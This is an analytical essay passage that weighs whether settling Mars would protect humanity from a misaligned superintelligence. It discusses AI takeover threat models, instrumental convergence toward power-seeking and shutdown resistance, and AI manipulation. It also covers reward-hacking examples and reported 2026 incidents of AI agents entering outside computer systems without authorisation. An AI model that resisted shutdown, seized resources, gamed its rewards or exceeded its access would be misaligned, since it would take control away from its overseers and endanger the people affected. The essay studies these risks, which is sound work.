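### Living without Earth

Every benefit described so far, direct or indirect, depends on a self-sufficient settlement, one that could survive the loss of its supply ships. Such a settlement is far harder to build than an inhabited base that relies on resupply.

Mars makes survival even harder. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, quoted in Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, points out that the air pressure is low enough to boil the saliva off an astronaut's tongue. Settlers would therefore have to make their own air and keep it from escaping for as long as they lived there. The surface also gets about as much radiation as nearby deep space, and the average temperature is around minus 80 degrees Fahrenheit (minus 62 Celsius). Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On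 An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* adds that nobody has tested whether people can reproduce and thrive on another planet. If settlers couldn't have children, even a well-engineered settlement would last only one lifetime.

There is little experience with sealed habitats. The one attempt to set up a complete one "failed spectacularly", according to Nautilus' *The Race to Colonize Mars Perpetuates a Dangerous Religion*. This is presumably Biosphere 2, a complex of giant glasshouses in Arizona that eight people entered for two years in 1991. They grew most of their own food, but the oxygen level fell so low that the managers had to pump in more from outside, which would not be possible on Mars.

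A settlement would also have to replace its machines, which is harder than producing food and air. The machines that make air need pumps, seals and computer chips, and chip factories need very pure chemicals and equipment from many specialised suppliers. A settlement that brought twenty years of spare parts would have that long to reproduce much of Earth's industry. It could manage with fewer people if AI ran the machinery, but that would bring along the danger the settlers were trying to escape.

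The timing is also discouraging. In a February 2026 post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026), Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon because it might take less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. Five months later he doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, so by his own estimates humans would probably lose control about a decade before the Martian city exists. A lunar city might be ready in time, but a ship can reach the Moon within days and a signal in little more than a second, so the quarantine and the delay would mostly disappear.

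Garrett also expects superintelligence to come first. He thinks it could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. Software can improve almost without physical limits, he argues, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the conditions in space. He finds it ironic that AI will probably be a key tool for settling other planets. This is also a problem, because an AI that could build a self-sufficient city on Mars in a few years would probably be close to the kind of AI the city was supposed to protect people from.

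Governments could slow AI down so that a settlement came first. But if they could hold AI back for the fifty years a settlement needed, they would already have much of the control over AI whose absence made people want a settlement.

### Shelters on Earth

Most of what a refuge on Mars could do, a refuge on Earth could do sooner and for much less money. Even after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, Earth had breathable air, liquid water and a magnetic field. Survivors of a similar disaster could eventually leave their bunker and live outside. A company could stock a bunker to protect a few thousand people from a plague or a nuclear winter for what it would cost to get the first few of them to Mars.

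Mars has some advantages over a bunker. Desperate people can't walk to Mars and break in. Settlers would live there all the time, raising children and practising the skills they needed, whereas bunkers tend to stand empty until an emergency, and their intended occupants may not reach them.

A bunker might be safer than a city on Mars from an AI that was looking for people, because it could be kept secret. Everyone would know where the Martian city was, and it would give off heat and radio signals. But hiding a bunker would also be difficult, since an AI that could read the concrete supplier's invoices might find it without having to search for it.

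Distance helps most against an AI that isn't looking for people. Suppose it only seeks energy and materials, and covers the Earth with mines, factories and power stations until the surface is too hot or polluted to live on. People in bunkers would die too, even though the AI never looked for them. People on Mars would live at least until it went there for materials. If this is the most likely way for an AI to kill people, Mars offers more protection than a bunker, even if it only delays the deaths of the people there.

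### Whether settlement lowers the risk in the long run

In his July post, Musk called Mars a stepping stone to millions of stars and said that reaching them would lengthen the probable life of consciousness by many orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity can count on such a long future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he examines the common belief that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will give way to a very safe one. People often cite space settlement as a reason to expect the safe period, but Thorstad isn't persuaded.

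Whether the danger passes matters a great deal. If humanity faces a risk r of destruction in every century, it will survive for (1 − r)/r more centuries on average. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is four centuries. A long future therefore requires the risk to become very low and stay there.

Whether more planets would achieve this depends on how the risk divides. Let c be the chance per century of a disaster that destroys people on every world at once, and let l be the chance that a separate, local disaster destroys those on any one world. With n worlds, the risk that everyone dies in a century is

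r = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − l^n)

If survivors always resettle the worlds they have lost, and l is 10 per cent, humanity can expect to last this many centuries:

| Number of worlds | Shared risk of 10% per century | Shared risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 9 |
| Two | 8 | 90 |
| Three | 9 | 499 |
| Ten | 9 | 999 |

Musk is right about the right-hand column, where nearly all the danger is local. There, a second and a third planet add tens of thousands of years to humanity's expected future. In the left-hand column, the second planet roughly doubles the expected future, but further planets add almost nothing because the shared risk remains.

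Ord's estimates suggest that the left-hand column is closer to the truth for now. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten from misaligned AI, about one in a thousand from nuclear war, and about one in ten thousand from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers together. These are one careful person's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, Mars would protect people best from the disasters that are least likely to happen.

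Settling other stars might eventually change this. An AI would need years to travel between stars, and people could perhaps prepare strong defences in that time. But nobody can reach another star yet, and a misaligned superintelligence could be built well before anyone does. Settling the galaxy may make humanity much safer once it has happened, but do little to help humanity survive until then.

### A second place to build one

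Settlers might also build a dangerous AI themselves, and governments on Earth would find it hard to stop them. A young settlement would have an unusually strong reason to want capable machines, because it would always be short of workers and each one would need expensive air and food.

More worlds therefore have two opposite effects. They give people somewhere to survive if one world falls, and they add places where things can go wrong. Suppose that Earth and Mars each have a chance p of building an AI that takes over its own planet, independently of each other, and that such an AI goes on to take the other planet with probability s. People lose both worlds if both build one, which has a chance of p², or if only one does and its AI spreads, which has a chance of 2p(1 − p)s. With Earth alone, the chance of losing everything is p. The second world lowers the risk if

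p² + 2p(1 − p)s < p

which simplifies to s < ½. The answer doesn't depend on p at all. If an AI that takes one planet is more likely than not to take the other, the settlement makes people less safe, however rare such AIs are.

This assumes that the settlers are as reckless as people on Earth. If Earth has a 10 per cent chance of building a dangerous AI and Mars only a 1 per cent chance, the settlement lowers the risk unless s is above about 92 per cent. If Mars never built one, the settlement could only lower the risk, though not by much if s were close to 100 per cent.

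So the settlers' safety depends on what they do with computers as well as how far away they live. Garrett's test beds would raise the chance of an accident on Mars, and Bruylant's colony would try to build the first self-improving AI in the solar system. A settlement meant as a refuge would have to do without the most capable AI, even when it was short of workers and suspected that Earth was developing it.

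## The case that intelligence does not bring that much power

How long a head start lasts depends on what an AI can do with its extra intelligence. Some critics accept that AI will become far better than people at many kinds of thinking but doubt that it could defeat them. If they are right, a large gap in intelligence would produce only a modest gap in capability, and having a few years' lead or owning most factories could matter a great deal.

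### People would have AI too

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that humans in a real conflict with an AI would use every tool they had, including AI. People often overlook this when they picture the conflict as a chess match between an AI and unaided humans.

Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by their goals. An AI with short-term goals produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. An AI with long-term goals pursues a strategy for years, and nobody can be sure it is good until it has played out. Only a long-term AI could try to take over the world, but they expect short-term AIs to do most of the useful work. A takeover attempt would then pit a long-term AI against humans with short-term AIs working for them.

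Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI at every level. Both firms have equally good engineers, so the all-AI firm wins easily only if an AI chief executive is much better than a human one. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive could understand why. An AI chief executive might have a better plan that nobody could explain without going through a vast number of possible moves and countermoves. The board would have to trust the plan blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would.

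People can also check many ideas that they could never have come up with. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, although it took humanity thousands of years to discover. A person with a good AI adviser might therefore get most of the benefit of the AI's intelligence while still making the decision.

In a footnote, Barak and Edelman mention an awkward precedent from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once programs became so strong that the human added nothing. A human chief executive working with AI could also come to add nothing, unless running a company differs from chess in some lasting way.

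Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, expects AI agents to have a substantial advantage over humans with tools in situations that change rapidly, but perhaps little advantage in large, slow tasks. For example, someone who multiplies quickly in their head can do it more often and more smoothly than someone who has to get out a calculator, but saving a few seconds hardly matters when buying a house, a decision that takes weeks. So humans with AI tools would do much better in a conflict that lasted decades than in one that lasted an afternoon. An AI that could choose when to strike would presumably prefer a short conflict.

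### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman also think intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A good weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but not at predicting the weather on a particular day next year. They expect strategy to work the same way in a world full of people who are hard to predict.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes army entrance tests taken by Swedish men. Doctors scored 7.4 on average and economists 7, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 and mayors 6.2. The chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, but their average score was less than one standard deviation above the mean. Barak and Edelman argue that if running a large organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly, its leaders would score in the top 0.1 per cent.

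In the same data, chief executives of larger companies scored higher. The average was 5.8 in companies with 10 to 24 employees and 6.2 in those with 25 to 249. Running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans, so intelligence may matter more there. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation, that companies may accept slightly less intelligence in return for something else, such as charisma. In any case, the Swedish averages differ by less than one standard deviation, which is far smaller than the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be.

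Barak and Edelman give a better reason for doubt, which is that AIs are hard to train on long tasks. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It would complete a task of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but a task of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position, but nobody can restart a company or a war to try a different decision.

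### The limit set by chaos

Some things are unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to show why. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Let ε be the error in the first measurement, and suppose that it grows e-fold, or about 2.7 times, in each unit of time. After t units the error is ε·e^t. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L, it lasts for

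T = ln(L/ε)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides ε by 1,000, which adds ln 1,000, or only about seven units of time, to T. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about fourteen. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and historical averages do better. More intelligence could improve the instruments and calculations, but quantum uncertainty would still leave some error to grow.

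Heninger (2023) gives the example of pinball. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An uncertainty the size of an atom therefore becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. A player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely, to the size of an atom, would let the player predict only eight or nine more bounces.

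Human brains may be just as hard to predict in detail. AI Impacts reports that where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow e-fold in less than a second. A brain scan a thousand times more precise would then extend a detailed forecast by less than seven seconds. This would make it very hard for an AI to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing messages on the simulation until one worked. It would also rule out the more elaborate takeover scenarios, in which an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a long chain of events that leads someone to build the AI a factory.

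But an AI wouldn't need to predict every neuron to manipulate people. Advertisers can predict fairly well how many customers will buy a cheaper phone, even though they can't predict what one customer will think in ten seconds. Con artists manage with even less information, because they watch how the victim reacts and adjust.

This is also how people play pinball. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter objects that the argument fails because a player can score very highly without being able to predict a dozen bounces. A cheat could also use a magnet or open the back of the machine.

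The mathematics supports the commenter. If someone measures and corrects the ball's path after every bounce, the error grows only fivefold before it shrinks again, so it doesn't build up over 12 bounces. Quick corrections can therefore replace long forecasts. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet humans live among chaotic systems and make plans that work. Chaos would protect people from a cleverer planner only if they had already found nearly all the regularities it could use.

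But corrections have to arrive in time. Even when Mars is closest, an AI on Earth would wait about six minutes to see the result of anything it did there, so it would have to leave the work to a program that acted alone. Chaos makes it hard to plan all of that program's actions in advance, so the AI would have to trust it to improvise.

### Where human power comes from

Grace thinks humans get their power mostly from sharing knowledge and working together, rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

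An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would not automatically have somewhat better technology than humanity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, worked on it. Grace argues that to outdo such a project alone, an AI would have to match a society rather than a person.

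A superintelligence could instead work inside human society, but then people could limit what it gained. If an AI designs a profitable drug, the profits go to the company that owns the AI. The AI might have no right to own property or vote, and people might not trust it to run anything important. Money, allies and a good reputation also bring power, and Grace knows of no good reason to assume that intelligence always outweighs them in the end.

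Grace's argument is less reassuring if there are many AIs than if there is one. Copies of an AI could form their own society, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and working together. She concludes that the risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to this part of her case in one line that said ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the machines in living cells that build proteins from genetic instructions. Soares seems to mean that the machinery for building extraordinary things is already everywhere, and that people mainly lack the understanding to write the right instructions. An AI with this understanding might not need a hundred thousand people or a chain of factories.

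Ribosomes show that very small machines can build copies of themselves and whole organisms. They are weaker evidence that anyone could design new ones by thought alone, because evolution made them through billions of years of trial and error. A designer could certainly be much faster than evolution, but Grace and Soares disagree about whether it could skip nearly all the trials.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor likewise separate an AI's capability from its power, and argue that humans are powerful largely because of their tools. On this view, an AI's power depends on what people let it use as well as on how clever it is. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

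The word "normal" has drawn objections. According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan expects AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive like Tim Cook, formerly of Apple. Barak and Edelman thought AI would have the least advantage in this job. If Narayanan is right, companies might still be able to overrule their AI, but they would need to keep some people who knew enough to do so.

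### Experiments, factories and permission

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that AI will change the world slowly, over decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both improved through practice, but a program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, while a car has to practise on roads where its mistakes can hurt people.

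Even a finished invention can take a long time to have much effect. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by just replacing steam engines with electric motors. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings around production lines, and then change how they hired, trained and managed their workers.

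Mistakes slow adoption further. One company's AI tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious about the next such tool, even if its makers say it is very intelligent.

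A hostile AI could ignore many of these delays. It wouldn't need a regulator's approval for a weapon, and it might not mind if early tests killed people. It also wouldn't need to persuade every hospital and factory to adopt it if it could gain control of a few important ones. oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects at first don't mean a technology will keep behaving like earlier ones.

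An AI can't ignore the time that physical processes take. A modern computer chip takes about three months to manufacture, so an AI testing new designs would have to wait that long for each round of results. Suppose it starts with a million possible designs, and in each round it can split the remaining designs into ten groups, test the groups, and keep the best one. It would need six rounds, or a year and a half, to find the best design. If it could test a thousand groups at once, it would need only two rounds, or six months.

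More equipment therefore saves time, and humans own the equipment. The AI could also save time by simulating designs. If it could rule out all but a thousand this way, it would need three rounds instead of six, even with the smaller laboratory. But it would still have to wait nine months, and during that time it would depend on the chip factory and the factory's suppliers of chemicals, electricity and spare parts. People could stop the work by cutting off any one of these that the AI couldn't replace.

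A head start in resources helps humans most when the AI needs something new and hard to make. It helps much less if the AI can win with what already exists, for example by breaking into a power station's computers instead of building its own power station.

### What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can do

Recent experiments partly support the critics, because they show that help with thinking often speeds up only part of a job. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI help completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

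If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. These numbers are too small to show that the help was useless. By a rough calculation, AI's true effect could be anywhere from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. But the trial suggests that good advice didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, so an AI trying to make a virus might do better to recruit experienced biologists.

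Even in software, where programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow, AI has increased coding much more than it has increased finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads showed no corresponding rise.

Suppose that only coding got faster, and that it became 2.8 times as fast. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if coding had originally taken about 36 per cent of the time. Even if AI then wrote code instantly, releases would be only about 56 per cent above the original level, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. This illustrates the critics' case well, but it holds only while people do the other stages. An AI that could also test products and decide what to build would remove much of the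 delay, though it still couldn't make people download the products.

AI systems also seem to rely heavily on instructions. The newsletter Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, which tests them on sixty research projects from eleven sciences, with help ranging from a full written procedure to just the goal and the data. Their scores fall sharply without the written procedure, and removing the rest of the help makes little further difference. Much of what scientists know is practical skill that nobody has written down, so an AI can't learn it just by reading everything.

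Other results from 2026 count against the critics. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that superior intelligence would make an AI much better at manipulating people, arguing that being cleverer than a dog is of limited use when trying to take its bone. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People may still be impossible to control in detail, but it is evidently possible to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

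AI systems can also work alone for much longer than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI completes in half its attempts. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

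In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the figure would rise from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, after seven doublings, or a little over two years. Training on long tasks has evidently been less of an obstacle than Barak and Edelman feared. But METR's tasks have checkable results, so most of them would count as short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long they take. A year of programming also differs greatly from a year of running a country, where opponents respond and people disagree about what counts as success.

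In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Even if AI tools can help defenders as much as attackers, defenders may not use them in time. But breaking into a computer system is much easier than keeping control of it once its owners notice, and a takeover would require the AI to keep control of many systems at once.

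All these systems needed people to run the computers and, in the laboratory trial, to do the work by hand. A superintelligence might take over the slow stages of a project as well as the quick ones, or find a plan that avoided the slow stages. It might teach a beginner to grow cells at the first attempt, but the cells would still take days to grow.

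## The case that a superintelligence would not want to pursue people

An AI that got past every delay would still need a reason to act against people, and a further reason to go after those who had moved to another planet. People who worry about AI usually expect it to act against humans because they are in its way, and hardly any expect it to hate humanity. They think power would be useful to it whatever its goals. Some critics reply that power is less useful than it looks, and others that a very capable AI would lose interest in power.

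### Why almost any goal might lead to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that unless its designers took special care, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot couldn't win games if it were turned off, and it would probably win more of them with more computers.

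Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He lists five things that would help with almost any final goal in many situations: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He concludes that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such goals to refuelling, since drivers have many destinations but nearly all of them need fuel.

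Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people file their tax returns without having an urge to. He also allows exceptions. For example, intelligence takes resources to run, so an agent may give it up when it has no more use for it. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

Of the five, acquiring resources matters most to anyone on Mars. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to build probes that repair and copy themselves. With one successful probe, it could gradually collect the resources of much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to defend it. Such an AI might come to Mars without wanting to find the people there.

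A small example shows why agents with many different goals might make the same choice. Suppose an agent ranks four outcomes at random, and three of them lie behind the left-hand door. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so it takes the left-hand door three times in four. Now suppose the right-hand door leads to an off switch, which is a single outcome, and the left-hand door leads to 99 things the agent could do if it stayed on. It would avoid the switch 99 times in 100, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

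In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains, they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might care about. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is higher the more weight the agent gives to future rewards, and the factor at the front turns a total into an average per step. If each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, a state that leads to only one permanent outcome has a power of 0.5, while a state that lets the agent settle in any of ten has a power of about 0.91. Turner and colleagues showed that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, states with more options have at least as much power,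 and that agents usually do best by moving towards them.

Turner had already softened an earlier claim that agents tend to seek states with more control over the future. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he admitted that one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

### Useful, but not always worth the trouble

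The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its mind first, since either would delay the milk. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Getting money may raise the chance of success compared with doing nothing, yet lower it compared with working on the goal directly.

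To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. The value she places on each way the world could turn out is independent of the value she places on any other. If she makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her power or keep her alive.

With three or more acts a bias appears, though it isn't one of Bostrom's. Let P(W) be the probability that an act leads to world W, and let σ be the standard deviation of Sia's desires, which is a measure of how widely they vary. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of an act's expected value is

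σ × √(sum of P(W)²)

For an act with a certain result, this is σ. For an act that could equally well lead to any of four worlds, it is only σ/2, because the good and bad possibilities tend to average out. An act whose value varies more widely is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. If Sia had to choose among one certain act and two of these uncertain ones, she would take the certain one about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. So she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining intelligence or technology generally does that, and a war against humanity could leave a great deal to chance.

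Decisions with several stages produce two more biases, and both work like the doors. If somebody shows Sia a different prize on each of ten days and lets her take only one, the first is probably not her favourite, so on the first day she waits nine times in ten. She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two outcomes, and changing her desires now would commit her to one of them. Keeping her desires leaves her two possible worlds to pick from and changing them leaves one, so she keeps them two times in three.

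But a preference for having choices isn't a preference for staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that brings the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to start with the roulette, because more of her possible plans begin that way. Getting rid of humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing decisions on her. And even if a bias made her more likely to exterminate people than to take up gardening, both might be very unlikely, just as people picking a number between one and a billion prefer round ones but hardly ever pick 500 million.

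Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, but his results depend heavily on them. An AI with random likes and dislikes about every detail of history would have no particular use for money. Developers, however, train AIs to finish projects and make profits, and money and computers help with both. They also reward persistence, because customers have little use for an AI that gives up easily. Training could therefore produce a much stronger tendency to seek resources than Gallow found, or a weaker one if developers managed to train AIs to ask before taking anything. Gallow himself says that armchair reasoning can't settle this and that people need to study what AI systems are likely to want.

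### How much power an AI would want

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The third, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is much stronger and is the one that threatens humanity. It says that many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose theirs. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will pay him every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

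Whether a modest concern for people would be enough to protect them depends on what else the AI wants. Suppose it gives human freedom a value of 1,000 and each paperclip a value of 1. It would sacrifice human freedom for 1,001 paperclips. But if the total value it placed on paperclips levelled off at 500, it would not sacrifice human freedom for any number of them. Thorstad calls the first case "rapid swamping" and thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect it. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but not so dangerous that people would need to flee to Mars.

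AI systems do learn goals that their designers didn't intend. One system, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would consider giving tumours to everyone alive to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

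This is rather weak evidence. The answer shows that the model knew what people would think of the plan, and Thorstad accepts that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell anyone. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 could probably have explained why they shouldn't have. But Thorstad is arguing that nobody has yet shown that a wide range of AIs would go as far as disempowering humanity, so he doesn't have to prove that AIs will be good.

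He doesn't think Turner's theorems show it either. An AI that avoids shutdown is harder to stop if it tries to take over, but that is no reason to think it would try. The theorems also depend on how one counts outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single off state with nine harmless dreams that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep in nine different fields. If three outcomes lie behind the other door, an agent that ranks the outcomes at random chooses the dreams nine times in twelve. If this works on real AIs, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If it fails because any sensible agent would see the dreams as much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour.

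Turner could reply that the outcomes in which the AI stays on really are different, because it might build ten houses or ten thousand, while hardly anyone would train an AI to care which field its sheep were in. That seems right, but then the argument depends on facts about training as well as a theorem. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If somebody shuffled his values at random, he would commit a crime three times in four. Adding more crimes to the list would raise those odds, but it wouldn't make a decent man more dangerous, because he didn't get his values at random.

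### One ambitious AI among many

Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, says only that *some* misaligned systems would seek power over people in ways that matter. If companies train fifty different AIs and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of seeking such power, there is about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) that at least one will.

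The ambitious AI would also become more important over time. Suppose all fifty start with equal resources, 49 keep only what they have, and one doubles its resources every year. After ten years, it would have about twenty times as much as the others combined. If settlers on Mars ever met an AI from Earth, it would probably be this one, however unusual its goals were.

However, the other 49 might not let an ambitious AI grow. They could help people contain it, at least if it started out no stronger than they were, and they would have a reason to help if it threatened what they already had. The chances also may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. In the extreme case, either all fifty AIs would be ambitious or none would, and the chance of at least one being ambitious would fall from 64 per cent to 2 per cent. But if all fifty were ambitious, people could not call on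 the other 49 for help.

### Whether an AI would keep its goals

Every argument so far assumes that the AI keeps the same goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. Imagine an AI that wants to make paperclips and abandons the goal on Tuesday. On Monday it does everything the goal requires. On Wednesday it makes no paperclips, but it no longer wants any. It never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. It may have had no good reason to change its goal, but that is a question about which ends to choose rather than how to achieve them.

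One might object that most people would refuse a pill that made them want to kill. Southan and colleagues can answer that someone who believes killing is wrong has a moral reason to refuse, and that defenders of instrumental convergence can't assume an AI would have such a reason. But their argument is less reassuring than it appears, because an AI may well keep its goals even if dropping them would break no rule of rationality. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. An AI that wants to make paperclips, and judges a change of goal by that current goal, will see that the change leads to fewer paperclips. Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list, thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on it.

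Settlers may not be better off with an AI whose goals change. It might stop wanting to harm them, but an AI that had left them alone for a century might also start interfering with them.

### An AI that is satisfied with little

In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith considers why an AI that could use all the world's water, energy and land would leave any for people. He suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself perfectly content with what it had, and he hopes it would. An AI at this "bliss point" would not want more of anything, whereas economists usually assume that people always want a little more of something.

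Smith sees a similar trend in rich societies, where people's consumption of goods has levelled off and they spend more on services. He suggests letting fairly smart AIs rewrite their goals, so that a dangerous one could become "a harmless stoner". The human example isn't very comforting, since people in rich countries stopped wanting more goods only after acquiring far more than they needed to live.

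Bostrom had already considered an AI with a very limited goal, such as making 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still be unsure it had counted correctly. Suppose its doubt starts at 1 per cent and each check removes nine tenths of what remains. The doubt never reaches zero, so an AI that didn't mind checking would keep checking for ever and look for more resources to check with. But if it disliked each check as much as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, it would stop after seven. A limited goal is therefore much safer in an AI that also dislikes using resources, and designers could try to build one.

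Smith also wants to speed up the development of space, where robots and computers cope far better than people, so that AIs and humans compete less for resources on Earth. This might be good for people on Earth, but it would be less good for anyone who had gone to Mars to get away from AI, since more AIs would be in space.

Telmo Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, thinks that a designed superintelligence would eventually do nothing. He gives the example of an AI that slides eight numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. It scores 100 for solving the puzzle, minus one for every move, so the best possible score on a two-move puzzle is 98. But if the AI can rewrite its scoring rule so that every position is worth infinity, it can beat 98 without solving anything. After that it has no reason to move another tile. Menezes argues that designers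 can't prevent this for ever, because a superintelligence would find a way round any protection they could think of.

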